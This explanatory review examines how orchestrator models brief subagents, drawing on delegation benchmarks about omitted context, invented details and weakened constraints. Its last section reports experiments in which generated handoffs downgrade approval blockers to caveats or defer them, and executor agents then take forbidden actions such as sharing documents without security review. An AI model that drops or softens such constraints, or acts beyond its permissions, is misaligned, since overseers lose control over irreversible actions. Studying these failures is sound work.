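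A brief that leaks little can still leave out information a role needs. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked half as much as GPT-5.5 on the assignment task (24.5 per cent against 49.1), but it also left out more than a third of what the roles needed. Giving every fragment to every role omits nothing, but it passes none of the scenarios. Sun and colleagues are strict about additions because a coder that receives the private tests meant for a reviewer can write code that passes those tests without solving the problem.

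### Background that several subagents share

PerspectiveGap groups its scenarios into ten patterns of roles and handoffs. In each scenario, one fragment holds background that several roles need. To assign it to a role, a model only had to write the fragment's number next to that role. Sun and colleagues report how often 27 of the models failed to do this for a role that needed the fragment. Across the patterns, the miss rate ranged from 12.1 to 38.7 per cent for roles that produce work and from 17.3 to 44.9 per cent for reviewers. It was higher for reviewers in nine of the ten patterns.

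These rates look high even compared with others in the same benchmark. In two of the patterns, Sun and colleagues also tracked a pair of instructions about which file to hand over, and models missed those 7.6 to 17.0 per cent of the time. In the same two patterns, models missed shared background 15.2 to 26.3 per cent of the time.

Sun and colleagues think shared background is easy to mishandle because it belongs to several roles, not only to the one whose task looks most closely related. When an orchestrator matches each fragment to a subagent, it can easily place a rule about writing code, but a description of the overall problem has no single obvious recipient. This explanation is plausible, though the benchmark doesn't test it directly. A simpler effect is that the chance of at least one omission grows with the number of roles that need the background. If an orchestrator gives it to each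 of four roles 80 per cent of the time, independently, all four will receive it only 41 per cent of the time.

Suppose the orchestrator in the supplier example starts three subagents to count deliveries, one to write the letter and one to check it. The instruction "Send nothing" clearly applies to the letter writer, but "Use only the contract database" applies to all five. If the letter writer and the checker aren't given the database rule, the writer might quote a complaint from an old email, and the checker would have no reason to object.

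Some prompts in PerspectiveGap put information where the subagent could not reach it in time. For example, the instruction to read a file was inside the file itself. A brief that told a subagent to "follow the manager's rule about sources" would have much the same defect, because the orchestrator can see the rule but a subagent that starts without the orchestrator's context cannot.

Sun and colleagues also think it is a mistake to forbid something the subagent would never have considered. That seems right for a subagent that only counts deliveries. But a subagent that has just written a letter and has access to email could easily consider sending it, so its brief should keep the prohibition even if a strict reading of "need" would leave it out.

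### Whether models know what to pass on

Models may omit information because they know what each subagent needs but fail to act on that knowledge when they write. Sun and colleagues designed the two tasks to detect this failure. A model with this problem should do well on the assignment task but badly on the writing task.

The pass rates don't support this as a general rule. Nineteen of the 33 models did better at assignment, but 14, including GPT-5.5, did better at writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5.9 per cent of the assignments and 25.5 per cent of the writing tasks.

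Pass rates reflect both omissions and additions, though, while coverage reflects only omissions. Coverage was lower in writing for 23 of the 33 models, including GPT-5.5, whose coverage fell from 96.2 to 92.8 per cent while its precision rose from 96.2 to 99.0. GPT-5.5 did better at writing because it added less, even though it left out a little more. GPT-5.4's coverage rose, but its precision fell from 91.6 to 84.0 per cent, and it passed almost nothing.

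Claude Sonnet 5 fits the explanation best. It assigned 94.4 per cent of the needed placements correctly, but the scoring program found only 57.6 per cent of them in its written prompts. The program recognises a fragment by its wording, so a model that paraphrases freely can lose coverage even when the subagent would understand the prompt. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their check against human annotators suggests such errors are rare overall. But they don't break the check down by model, so Sonnet 5's drop could come from real omissions, heavy paraphrase or both. The same doubt applies to the average fall in coverage, which is only about four points.

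A scratchpad experiment also counts against the explanation. Sun and colleagues told three small models to list which fragments each subagent needed, and why, before writing the prompts. The program scored only the prompts. If a model knew the answer but failed to use it, writing the answer down first should have helped. Gemini 3.5 Flash seemed most likely to benefit, since on the main benchmark it had passed 19.1 per cent of assignments but only 0.9 per cent of writing tasks. With the scratchpad, its distractor leakage fell from 42.7 to 0.9 per cent, but its pass rate also fell, from 1.8 per cent to zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at 2.7 per cent and GPT-5.4 mini fell from 1.8 per cent to zero, while both leaked the distractor about twice as often.

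Sun and colleagues found that a single worked example raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's pass rate by 80 percentage points on scenarios with two roles and by 30 on scenarios with three. One or two examples made little or no difference on scenarios with five roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini passed no scenarios with or without examples. Each comparison used only ten scenarios.

More reasoning did not reliably help either. On 30 scenarios, GPT-5.5 passed 63.3 per cent at medium effort and 53.3 per cent at both low and high. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed none at low effort, 16.7 per cent at medium and 6.7 per cent at high. The ten-point drop from medium to high is only three scenarios for each model, so it is weak evidence that extra reasoning does harm. But the results don't support the idea that an orchestrator would write complete briefs if it reasoned for longer.

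### How far to trust the answer key

Sun and colleagues wrote the answer keys themselves. All five authors checked the keys for consistency, but no outside annotators did, and some of the decisions are debatable. In the five-agent scenario, the key assigns the rule to keep the solution file lean to the coder but not to the code reviewer. The reviewer judges that file and could reasonably be expected to know the rule, but a model that gave it to the reviewer would fail the whole scenario.

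The need-only rule is also open to dispute. Following Yan's advice to share as much context as possible would produce prompts that PerspectiveGap marks as failures, so strict pass rates measure agreement with one policy for dividing information. This objection applies less to coverage, because both policies require the orchestrator to pass on what a subagent needs.

The benchmark is probably easier than real delegation in one respect, because its fragments are already separated and labelled. A real orchestrator has to find a remark about a supplier's name in a long conversation and recognise that it matters.

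The greater limitation is that Sun and colleagues didn't run any subagents. A subagent might recover a missing fragment, or might not need it. PerspectiveGap shows that models often write incomplete prompts, but it doesn't measure how much the omissions harm the subagents' work.

### What a lost detail does to the work

Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) provide some of this missing evidence in *AppSci-Bench*. They had seven models build AI agents for simulated businesses, such as one that reviews documents for breaches of company policy. In their software, an orchestrator interviews a simulated business user and delegates the coding to a subagent. The subagent can open files in the shared workspace, but each call starts a new conversation, and the subagent receives none of the orchestrator's context except what the orchestrator writes in that call. The finished agent then runs on test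 cases that the orchestrator has not seen.

Most lost context is hard to trace, so Srivastava and colleagues looked at the names of the fields through which the finished agent receives and returns data, since these appear literally in the code. An attached document, for instance, arrives in a field called `file_data`. This name is in the orchestrator's system prompt, but the coding subagent receives it only if the orchestrator includes it in the brief. The orchestrator's instructions require it to include relevant context, but they don't require it to copy field names exactly.

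Srivastava and colleagues checked two things. On the three tasks with attachments, a build failed if its code never mentioned `file_data`. On the three tasks with a fixed response format, it failed if the test system rejected at least half of its answers for breaking that format. They then traced each failure back to one of three sources:

- An **elicitation gap** means that the orchestrator never obtained the field name.
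- A **handoff loss** means that the orchestrator had the name but did not include it in any call to the subagent.
- An **implementation error** means that the orchestrator passed the name on and the subagent still got it wrong.

A handoff loss occurs when the brief omits a requirement, and an implementation error occurs when the subagent doesn't follow the brief. An elicitation gap occurs before the brief is written, when the model fails to obtain a requirement from the user, so writing a better brief would not close it. Such gaps are common in this setting. Even Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven models at questioning the business user, obtained only 65 per cent of the requirements, while human participants obtained 83 per cent.

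One build by Claude Opus 4.8 shows how a handoff loss happens. The orchestrator mentioned that the input could include files and described the document's text as whatever was in the input, so the subagent had to guess the field name. It wrote code that looked for fields called `content`, `data` and `b64`. As a result, the finished agent never saw the contract it was supposed to review, and the build scored 0.37. In another build, the orchestrator told the subagent to decode the "file data", and that build scored 0.50.

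Handoff losses affected 29 of the 292 builds that produced code, or 9.9 per cent. All 29 concerned attachments, so the rate was 23 per cent on the three tasks that had them. Compliance review accounted for 24 of the losses, which Srivastava and colleagues attribute to the lack of a section on the interface in that task's description. The description for customer calls mentions `file_data` by name, and that task had one loss in 42 builds. None of the 25 failures over response fields was a handoff loss; 19 were elicitation gaps and 6 were implementation errors.

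The rate is a lower bound on how often this detail is lost. An orchestrator sometimes omits the field name from the first brief and supplies it in a later call, after the subagent has written the code. Srivastava and colleagues count that as an implementation error, even though the omission caused the error. The audit also doesn't cover lost business rules or lost user answers, which leave no such mark in the code.

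Stronger models lost the field less often. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost it in 18 builds each, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost it in 4 of 18, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, lost it in 8 of 18. When Srivastava and colleagues ran Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in Claude Code and Codex, where the agent that writes the code can read the interface file directly, all three read attachments every time. This is good evidence that the losses came from the handoff rather than a general inability to handle the field.

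On compliance review, builds with a handoff loss scored 0.18 on average and the others scored 0.44. The omission must account for some of this gap, because an agent that can't open a document can't review it properly. But the two groups also differ in which models built them. Each model made six compliance builds, and Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the field, so their 12 builds make up two thirds of the 18 in the higher-scoring group. Both are strong models that would probably have scored well anyway. The two Opus 4.8 builds differ by only 0.13, but two builds are far too few to settle the size of the effect.

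Srivastava and colleagues suspect that other lost context also lowered scores, but the comparison they base this on provides little evidence about handoffs. Opus 5's best score was 59.1 per cent in Claude Code and 55.7 per cent in their own software. Both scores average the worst of three builds on each test case. With a self-improvement setting turned off, however, Opus 5 scored higher in their software than in Claude Code, 55.7 per cent to 51.7.

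### Leaving out the purpose

The manager's last sentence, "I need this for the January renewal decision", gives the purpose of the request. Because it assigns no task and sets no restriction, an orchestrator could easily assume it was the only one that needed this information and leave it out of the briefs. But the purpose is relevant to every subagent. A subagent can use it to settle questions that its brief leaves open, such as whether a run of late deliveries in early 2025 still matters if the supplier has been punctual since.

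Knowing the purpose of a task also helps a subagent notice when the task no longer makes sense. Suppose the contract database shows that the worst performer's contract runs until 2029. A subagent that knows about the January decision can report that this supplier's contract is not up for renewal. A subagent told only to compare records and write a letter will probably write the letter, and the orchestrator, which never opened the contract, may pass it to the manager without comment. Neither PerspectiveGap nor AppSci-Bench separates the loss of purpose from the loss of other background, so how often this happens is unknown.

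Leaving the original request out of the brief can also matter for safety. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies delegation in which the subagent sees only a rewritten instruction. Such a subagent may have no grounds to object to work it would otherwise refuse.

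## Details the orchestrator adds

The faulty supplier brief contains two phrases that the manager never wrote, "late-delivery rates" and "asking for a discount". A rule against adding anything would have kept both out, but the subagent would then have had to choose its own way of ranking suppliers. Someone has to make an open request more specific before it can be acted on. This becomes a problem when the orchestrator makes a choice the manager would reject, because the subagent usually can't tell which words came from the manager.

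### Why a request has to become more definite

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) recall Borges's story of a map so accurate that it grew as large as the empire. Likewise, a description that settled every detail of a picture would be about as long as a list of its pixels. Useful requests leave most details open. The manager didn't choose a font for the letter and presumably doesn't care which one is used.

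*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines a request q as ambiguous if its set of valid answers, A(q), has more than one member. The user's preferences, P, are the smallest set of further details that picks out the answer she wants, and she would accept any reasonable choice on anything outside P. One of the paper's examples is a query about performance and seniority, where seniority could mean age, rank or joining date. For the supplier request, the font is outside P and the meaning of "worst" is almost certainly inside it. The orchestrator can't see P, so it has to guess which missing details matter to the user.

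Delegation adds some pressure to fill in details the request left open. The scoring guide in *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as orchestrators, rewards delegated tasks that are concrete, bounded and actionable, and lists vague assignments such as "check this" among the common failures. This is sensible advice, but "compare late-delivery rates" fits it better than "find the worst performer", even when the manager asked for the worst performer.

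### Context, measures and premises

Suppose the orchestrator adds to the brief that one supplier changed its name in 2025, which the manager mentioned earlier. This detail is correct, and it helps the subagent find the right records without changing what the manager asked for.

An orchestrator can also add correct context that the user didn't provide. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose checkout page keeps timing out and who asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, with only the response lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. An orchestrator that read the logs would be right to add "charge each order exactly once", even though the user never stated that requirement. In 100 recorded coding sessions, 56 per cent of first instructions omitted something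 that later proved necessary. Users added useful requirements later, and 52 per cent of these could have been found in the project itself.

"Late-delivery rates" is a different kind of addition because it puts a measure in place of the aim. The manager wants to know which supplier has served the firm worst, and the rate is a reasonable indicator of that. The two can come apart, though, as they did in the earlier example, where one supplier was often a day late and another occasionally a month late. The measure also decides what the subagent looks at. A subagent told to compare rates has no reason to open the records of short shipments or damaged goods, and it can return a flawless table without them. If the orchestrator then reports that supplier A is "the worst performer" and drops the words "by late-delivery rate", the manager will read a count as a judgement. (Subgoals in hierarchical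 planning can displace the overall goal in a similar way.)

The discount is an unsupported premise, and so is an invented fact, such as a claim that supplier A's contract expires in January when nobody has checked.

An orchestrator's choice of measure is also hard to question later. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that an ambiguous request tends to be recognizable because its wording contains the competing readings. "Worst performer", for example, could refer to several measures. Once the orchestrator has replaced it with "late-delivery rates", the subagent sees a clear instruction with nothing to ask about.

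Instructions for rewriting requests often try to prevent this. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) turns incomplete questions into self-contained ones with a prompt that tells the model to include essential context without broadening or narrowing the scope. These rules work well for a supplier's change of name but help little with "worst performer", because choosing any measure of performance narrows the request.

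### How *Lost in Delegation* tested orchestrators

The best evidence on what orchestrators add comes from *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026). The paper tests whether prompts requesting several independent facts get more accurate answers when subagents do the lookups than when one agent does them all.

| Dataset | Each prompt requests | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|---|
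| Books | Release years of five titles | 2014–2019, 120 prompts | 2026, 20 prompts |
| Nobel Prize | Ages of the laureates in one category and year | 2014–2019, 34 prompts | 2025–2026, 12 prompts |
| GDP | Real growth rates of four countries | 2019, 30 prompts | 2025, 30 prompts |
| Products | Launch years of four award-winning products | 2021, 30 prompts | 2026, 30 prompts |

The older facts come from before every model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. The newer ones come from after it, so the models could not have learned them in training.

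Four models took part: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B. All date from 2025, and the orchestrator and its subagents always ran on the same model. Each model worked in four set-ups:

- With no tools, it answered from memory.
- As a single agent, it could search the web and open pages.
- Under forced delegation, an orchestrator without web access had to hand every lookup to a subagent that could search.
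- Under optional delegation, the orchestrator could answer a question itself if it thought it knew the answer.

Subagents started with only the orchestrator's brief and returned only a final answer, much like ordinary Claude Code subagents. The table shows the share of facts each set-up got right, averaged over models and datasets.

| Set-up | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
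| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Forced delegation did as well as a single agent on older facts but fell 9 points behind on newer ones. Across the 32 combinations of model, dataset and period, it was worse than the single agent in 21 and better in 10. Optional delegation was worse in 22 and better in 7, partly because orchestrators answered 21 per cent of items from memory and got some of them wrong.

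Individual results differed widely from the averages. On GDP growth for 2025, GPT-5 scored 0.89 as a single agent, 0.43 under optional delegation and 0.35 under forced delegation. Qwen3-30B, the weakest of the four as a single agent, gained from forced delegation in six of its eight conditions, by as much as 25 points on new products.

### Additions that help with old books and mislead with new ones

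Stojanovska and colleagues used another model to compare the first brief for each book with the original request and identify what the orchestrators had added. They report this analysis only for Books. GPT-5 added the most. Under forced delegation, it specified the medium (such as novel, film or song) for up to 98 per cent of the older titles.

The next table shows how often GPT-5's additions were correct. For the single agent, the comparison used its first search query instead of a brief.

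| GPT-5 set-up | Author, older books | Medium, older books | Author, new books | Medium, new books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 96% | 91% | 0% | 63% |
| Forced delegation | 95% | 93% | 0% | 6% |
| Optional delegation | 84% | 76% | 0% | 4% |

When GPT-5 was forced to delegate, the medium it added to its briefs was right 93 per cent of the time for older books and 6 per cent of the time for new ones. The authors it added were right 95 per cent of the time for older books.

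These percentages cover only the briefs that contained the detail, so they don't mean that 94 per cent of new books got a wrong medium. GPT-5 added authors to new books much less often than to old ones. It still answered 60 per cent of the new books correctly under forced delegation, so either it added a medium to fewer than half of them, or it often reached the correct answer despite a wrong medium.

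The orchestrator adds details in both periods. For *Sebring*, a 2016 novel, it added the author's name (Kristen Ashley), which helped the subagent find the right work. These details came from the orchestrator's training, which gave it good information about a 2016 novel but none about a 2026 one. When a model's training didn't cover a title, it can easily supply details about something else with the same name.

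The experiment's wording probably encouraged the guessing. Orchestrators were told to make each subproblem self-contained, which a bare title is not. The Books prompt that Stojanovska and colleagues quote reads "the release year for each of the following" and then lists titles, apparently without calling them books. People use "release year" more often for films and songs than for novels. The orchestrator therefore had a reason to specify what kind of work each title was, but no sound basis for doing so when the title was new.

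Much the same problem arose earlier in search engines. *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (2025) studied models that add terms to a user's search. When a model lacked knowledge of the subject, it could add entities that don't exist, which is a form of invention. When the query was ambiguous, it could sharpen the query by favouring one meaning, and so exclude relevant documents.

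### A correct answer to the wrong question

*The Night We Met* is a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. It is also the title of a song by the band Lord Huron, which GPT-5 knew from its training. When the novel's title appeared in a request, the error took three steps:

1. GPT-5, as orchestrator, wrote a brief for the release year of the song "The Night We Met" by Lord Huron.
2. The subagent answered 2015, which is correct for the song.
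3. The system therefore gave the user the wrong year for the novel.

The subagent's work matched its brief, so a reader could have found this mistake only by comparing the brief with the request and noticing that nothing in the request pointed to a song. The mistake counts as invention under this reference's definitions, although it's a borderline case. The orchestrator could fairly have sharpened an open request by naming a medium, but it named a particular work without evidence that the user meant it.

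Finding evidence against a false premise doesn't always help the subagent either. *The Calamity Club* is a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, but GPT-5, the orchestrator, asked a subagent for the year of the most notable film or short film with exactly that title. The novel appeared in the subagent's search results three times. The subagent still guessed 1913, and GPT-5 adopted that answer.

### Why a single agent recovers more easily

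GPT-5 also made bad guesses as a single agent. When it added a medium to its first search for a new book, the medium was wrong 37 per cent of the time, and when it added an author, the author was always wrong. It still got 91 per cent of the new books right.

If a single agent wrongly guesses that a request is about a film, the guess only makes its search worse. The request is still in its context, so when the results include a new novel with the right title, it can see that the novel fits and drop the guess. When an orchestrator puts the same guess in a brief, it becomes part of the subagent's task. The novel then looks irrelevant to the subagent, which doesn't have the original request to check it against.

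Stojanovska and colleagues give this explanation, and it fits their examples well, but their set-ups differ in other ways that could also matter. A single agent could divide ten searches among five books as it liked, while each subagent call allowed only two searches. The subagents also had instructions to skip the tools if they already knew the answer, and a brief about a familiar song makes that more likely. The experiment did not include the most direct test, a condition in which subagents inherited the original request.

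The supplier brief has the same weakness. A single agent that began by counting late deliveries might notice that supplier B's few late orders were each a month overdue, and reconsider what "worst" should mean. A subagent briefed to compare late-delivery rates could notice this too, but it would have no reason to think the measure could still change.

### Other causes of the losses

GPT-5's fall on GDP, the most striking result in the study, isn't good evidence about invented details, because the analysis of additions doesn't cover GDP and the requests for 2019 and 2025 used the same sets of countries. Under forced delegation, GPT-5 scored 0.98 on the 2019 figures, although it could recall only 38 per cent of them without tools, so it could evidently brief subagents on growth rates it didn't know.

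Stojanovska and colleagues link the GDP losses to retrieval failures that weren't visible to the orchestrator. In one case, the orchestrator told a subagent to use the World Bank's website, which blocked automated visitors. The subagent didn't report this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Across all the datasets, websites blocked 13 per cent of page visits by single agents and 17 per cent under forced delegation. On the affected items, single agents answered about 73 per cent correctly, compared with 54 per cent under forced delegation. The affected items differed between set-ups, so harder questions may explain some of the gap.

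Orchestrators also delegated the same task again after 6.4 per cent of correct answers about older facts and 8.8 per cent of those about newer ones. GPT-5 repeated up to 54 per cent of its delegations on the 2019 GDP questions, where its accuracy was close to perfect, so the repetition mostly wasted effort. Orchestrators rarely rejected a correct answer outright (0.3 per cent or less). In one such case, gpt-oss-120b's subagent correctly dated *A Gathering of Shadows* to 2016, but the orchestrator rejected this because it conflicted with the 2022 date in its memory.

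Changing the prompts helped little. An instruction to report inaccessible pages raised GPT-5's score on the 2025 GDP questions from 0.35 to 0.44 under forced delegation, still far below the single agent's 0.89. The same instruction lowered gpt-oss-120b's score from 0.73 to 0.64. An instruction not to repeat equivalent searches cut the share of such repeats from 19.4 to 17.7 per cent for Qwen3-30B but raised it slightly for GPT-5.

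Stojanovska and colleagues did not test an instruction against unsupported details. They argue that a blanket ban would also remove helpful ones, such as who wrote *Sebring*. That is plausible, but allowing the orchestrator to add details only if it labels them as guesses might keep most of the benefit. The study did not test this narrower rule, and newer models may in any case be better at detecting when a title is unfamiliar to them.

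### How models fill gaps in a request

Agents also fill gaps when there is no delegation. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search the web at length and write cited reports. They first collected 203 cases in which three junior researchers had to rephrase a question after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of these, the final question contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first questions, 45 per cent lacked scope, such as a period or a population, 37 per cent lacked precise terms and 33 per cent lacked preferences about the answer.

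They then removed such details from benchmark questions and scored each answer against the original question. One question was about nebulised tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, the agent wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across the tests, the agents' citations supported their claims about as well as before, but their reports strayed from what the user wanted to know.

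The agents' searches suggest where the replacement details came from. When scope was removed, fewer of the words in their searches came from the user's question, and generally more had no visible source. Wen and colleagues think these words reflect what the models learned in training, which would make them similar to GPT-5's song.

A model's guesses about unstated requirements are often right. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found that models met 41.1 per cent of unstated requirements at least 98 per cent of the time. They did best on formatting, at 70.7 per cent, and worst on requirements that apply only in certain conditions, at 22.9 per cent. But success rates varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another for unstated requirements as for stated ones. Stating every requirement didn't solve the problem, because accuracy could fall by 19 per cent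 as the list grew. The models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones can probably handle longer lists.

Agreement between agents doesn't show that they guessed correctly. *TestJack* (2026) audited 113 programming tasks whose authors had written and reviewed the prompts, and 29 of the prompts still left a requirement open. In one case, all 30 attempts used the same reading, but the reference solution used another. Similarly, an orchestrator that had three subagents check "late-delivery rates" could get three approvals because the subagents all read the term the same way, even if that reading was wrong.

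A wrong guess does more harm when the agent can act on it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents including Claude Code and Codex unclear instructions for running software systems. Ambiguity about which system the user meant was the main reason agents acted on the wrong one. For the manager, the equivalent would be a letter sent to the wrong supplier.

### When models ask the user instead

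An orchestrator that is unsure what "worst" means could ask. Models seldom do, even when they can recognise the ambiguity. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions with several valid answers. Most of the models recognised the ambiguity when asked about it directly, typically in 60 to 80 per cent of cases. But they asked a clarifying question at most about 5 per cent of the time when simply asked to answer, and even less often when they also had relevant documents.

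Newer models still usually answer without first asking for clarification. Wen and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 asked in 12.6 to 18.1 per cent of runs when they removed scope, terms and preferences from the request, but in 0 to 1.7 per cent when they removed only the scope. This is worrying for delegation, since an orchestrator is much more likely to get a request missing one detail than one missing all three.

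In three of the four conditions Wen and colleagues tested, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more quality than runs in which it didn't notice a gap. They suggest that agents notice the larger gaps, where any guess is likely to be wrong. That seems right, so the comparison doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm. Stating it at least gives the user something to correct.

Simply telling a model to ask more questions creates its own problems. Dutta and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with a simulated user who revealed a preference only when the model asked about it or got it wrong. On one set of ambiguous questions, an instruction to seek clarification cut wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but it also more than doubled the length of conversations and raised repeated questions from 0.12 to 1.83. The share of conversations with no wrong assumptions or needless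 questions fell from 32 to 25 per cent. A more careful prompt, written after a review of 600 earlier conversations, raised that share to 39 per cent.

Models are also poor at choosing what to ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), models with full information solved 86 to 91 per cent of database tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide whether to ask a person for missing information, the best model solved 38 per cent. On one set of planning tasks in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but was no more likely to learn a fact that mattered than a matched fact that didn't.

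Pranav M R and colleagues offer a way to decide which questions are worth asking. Let h be the conversation so far, a a possible question, o the user's answer, y the finished work and U(y) its value to the user. The value of the question is:

V(a | h) = E[max over y of E(U(y) | h, a, o)] − max over y of E(U(y) | h)

The first term is the best result the assistant can expect after hearing the answer, averaged over the answers it might get. The second is the best it can expect without asking.

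Suppose the orchestrator thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the manager would rank suppliers by late-delivery rate and a 30 per cent chance that she would rank them by total days of delay. A letter to the right supplier scores 1 and any other scores 0. If the two measures point to different suppliers, relying on the more likely measure scores 0.7 on average and asking the manager first scores 1, so asking gains 0.3, less the trouble of answering. If both measures point to the same supplier, asking gains nothing. The orchestrator could therefore have a subagent calculate both, and interrupt the manager only if they disagree. Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small model on a related principle for image-generation requests, and it helped 76 people get closer to the picture they wanted with fewer questions.

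This method works only for gaps the orchestrator has noticed, and some are much easier to notice than others. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred parts of 48 tasks and ran them with five models in four harnesses. When the goal was unclear or missing, the share of runs that completed the task fell by 57 percentage points. When the constraints were unclear or missing, completion fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the original constraints fell by 73. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would allow much of the unfinished work to be completed but would not prevent most of the violations. An agent may ask for a missing goal because it gets stuck without one, but it can finish the whole job without meeting anything that would make it ask about a missing constraint such as "Send nothing".

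## Requirements reworded as advice

An orchestrator can also word a constraint in a way that gives the subagent no reason to obey it. A faithful brief for the supplier letter might include "Send nothing until the manager approves the letter." If the orchestrator instead writes "The manager's approval is still outstanding," the brief still mentions approval but only reports a fact. A subagent that treats the job as unfinished until the letter is sent could send it and add that approval will follow.

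Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, describe this as a loss of "operational force". They say a constraint has force when the agent has it available at the moment of acting, it is tied to the authority under which the agent acts, someone can check the action's effects against it, and the record later shows why the action was allowed. "Approval is still outstanding" meets at best the first of these conditions. It isn't tied to sending, so there is nothing to check the sending against. In one of their examples, a coding agent's rule against deleting files outside the authentication module becomes "clean up irrelevant files". This is a position paper whose experiment concerns leaks of private information, so it doesn't measure how often rewording has this effect.

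### The four fields of a blocker

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on rewording. The researchers, a different group from the one that built PerspectiveGap, study blockers, which are conditions that rule out certain actions until someone resolves them. They represent each blocker with four fields, written z = (s, q, o, f).

| Field | What it records | In the manager's request |
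|---|---|---|
| s, stop status | That the action is off limits for now | Do not send the letter |
| q, prerequisite | What has to happen first | Approval of the letter |
| o, responsible authority | Who can resolve the condition | The purchasing manager |
| f, fallback | What the agent may do in the meantime | Return the draft to her |

"Send nothing until the manager approves the letter, and return the draft to her" covers all four fields in 14 words. "The manager's approval is still outstanding" states the prerequisite and implies the authority, but omits the stop and the fallback. The length of the brief therefore has little to do with whether a requirement is weakened.

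### From reviewer to executor

Sun and colleagues invented a set of office tasks, such as exporting customer data, sharing documents outside a company and changing audit logs. For each task they fixed the permissions, the blocker and a short list of possible actions in advance. Three model roles then handled it in turn:

1. A reviewer with the full record identified the blocker. The main analysis covers 1,296 runs, and the reviewer was right in all of them.
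2. A generator turned the review into a handoff, which consisted of some text, a recommended action and status fields, such as whether a blocker was active.
3. An executor read the handoff and chose an action. It could see the goal and the possible actions, but not the full policy or whether anyone had given approval.

One task was to send a redacted summary about a vendor before a deadline. Policy required a security review before anything went outside the company, and nobody had approved this document. The reviewer flagged the missing approval. The generator kept this in the handoff but called the approval "a formality that will be completed after" and said it should not hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledged that approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

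The executor was told to treat the handoff as authoritative, which affects all the results. It had to use the fallback if the handoff contained an explicit blocker or an explicit duty to check for approval, but not if it contained only a caveat.

The study scored the handoff text and the executor's action separately. A handoff counted as deactivating the blocker if it presented the blocker as a caveat, postponed it, left it out or lost too much of the information needed to act on it. This measure mixes omission with weakening. A run counted as a forbidden action if the executor chose something the task's permissions ruled out. When the handoff carried the blocker forward directly, the rates of deactivation and forbidden actions were both zero.

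### Five ways to weaken a blocker

The researchers used five transformations to produce damaged handoffs. The last column gives an invented example of each, applied to the supplier letter.

| Transformation | How it works | Applied to the supplier letter |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Shortens the record, losing fields or turning a stop into a caveat | "Letter to supplier A drafted, approval pending." |
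| Plan assimilation | Puts a plan or deadline first, so the blocker looks like a detail of work already under way | "The letter goes out on Thursday, ahead of the January decision. Sort out approval along the way." |
| Convergence | Repeats that everyone agrees or that the risk is low | "All reviewers consider the letter low-risk. Approval is the one loose end." |
| Ownership deferral | Passes the unresolved approval on to a later agent as an optional check | "Whoever sends the letter can confirm approval if needed." |
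| Precedent substitution | Offers an earlier case in place of current permission | "The manager approved a similar letter in March." |

None of these sentences contradicts the requirement that the manager approve the letter, and most could be accurate. In the plan assimilation example, her purpose, the January decision, even becomes a reason to send the letter before she has read it.

The study's own cases are similar. In one compressed handoff, the generator left out that a ticket's approval was not transferable, so the approval carried over to a copy of the ticket. In a case of plan assimilation, the generator treated redacting the vendor summary as enough preparation for sharing it. In a case of ownership deferral, an old memory note looked like authorisation, and the executor was made responsible for getting approval but not told who could give it.

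### Why damaged text and forbidden actions diverge

The table gives rates for several versions of the five transformations. Multihop compression passes the record through a series of summaries. The third column gives the share of handoffs in which the fallback had disappeared or weakened. The paper reports this share separately for only some conditions.

| Condition | Blockers deactivated | Fallback lost | Forbidden actions |
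|---|---|---|---|
| Compression that preserves the structured fields | 27.8% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Multihop compression | 97.2% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| Plan assimilation | 65.3% | 34.7% | 29.2% |
| Convergence, repeated low-risk framing | 76.4% | 38.9% | 33.3% |
| Convergence, appeal to consensus | 35.0% | not separate | 25.0% |
| Ownership deferral | 76.7% | not separate | 60.8% |
| Precedent substitution | 38.3% | not separate | 24.2% |

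Multihop compression damaged almost every handoff but led to a forbidden action in fewer than a third of runs. Ownership deferral damaged fewer handoffs but led to forbidden actions nearly twice as often.

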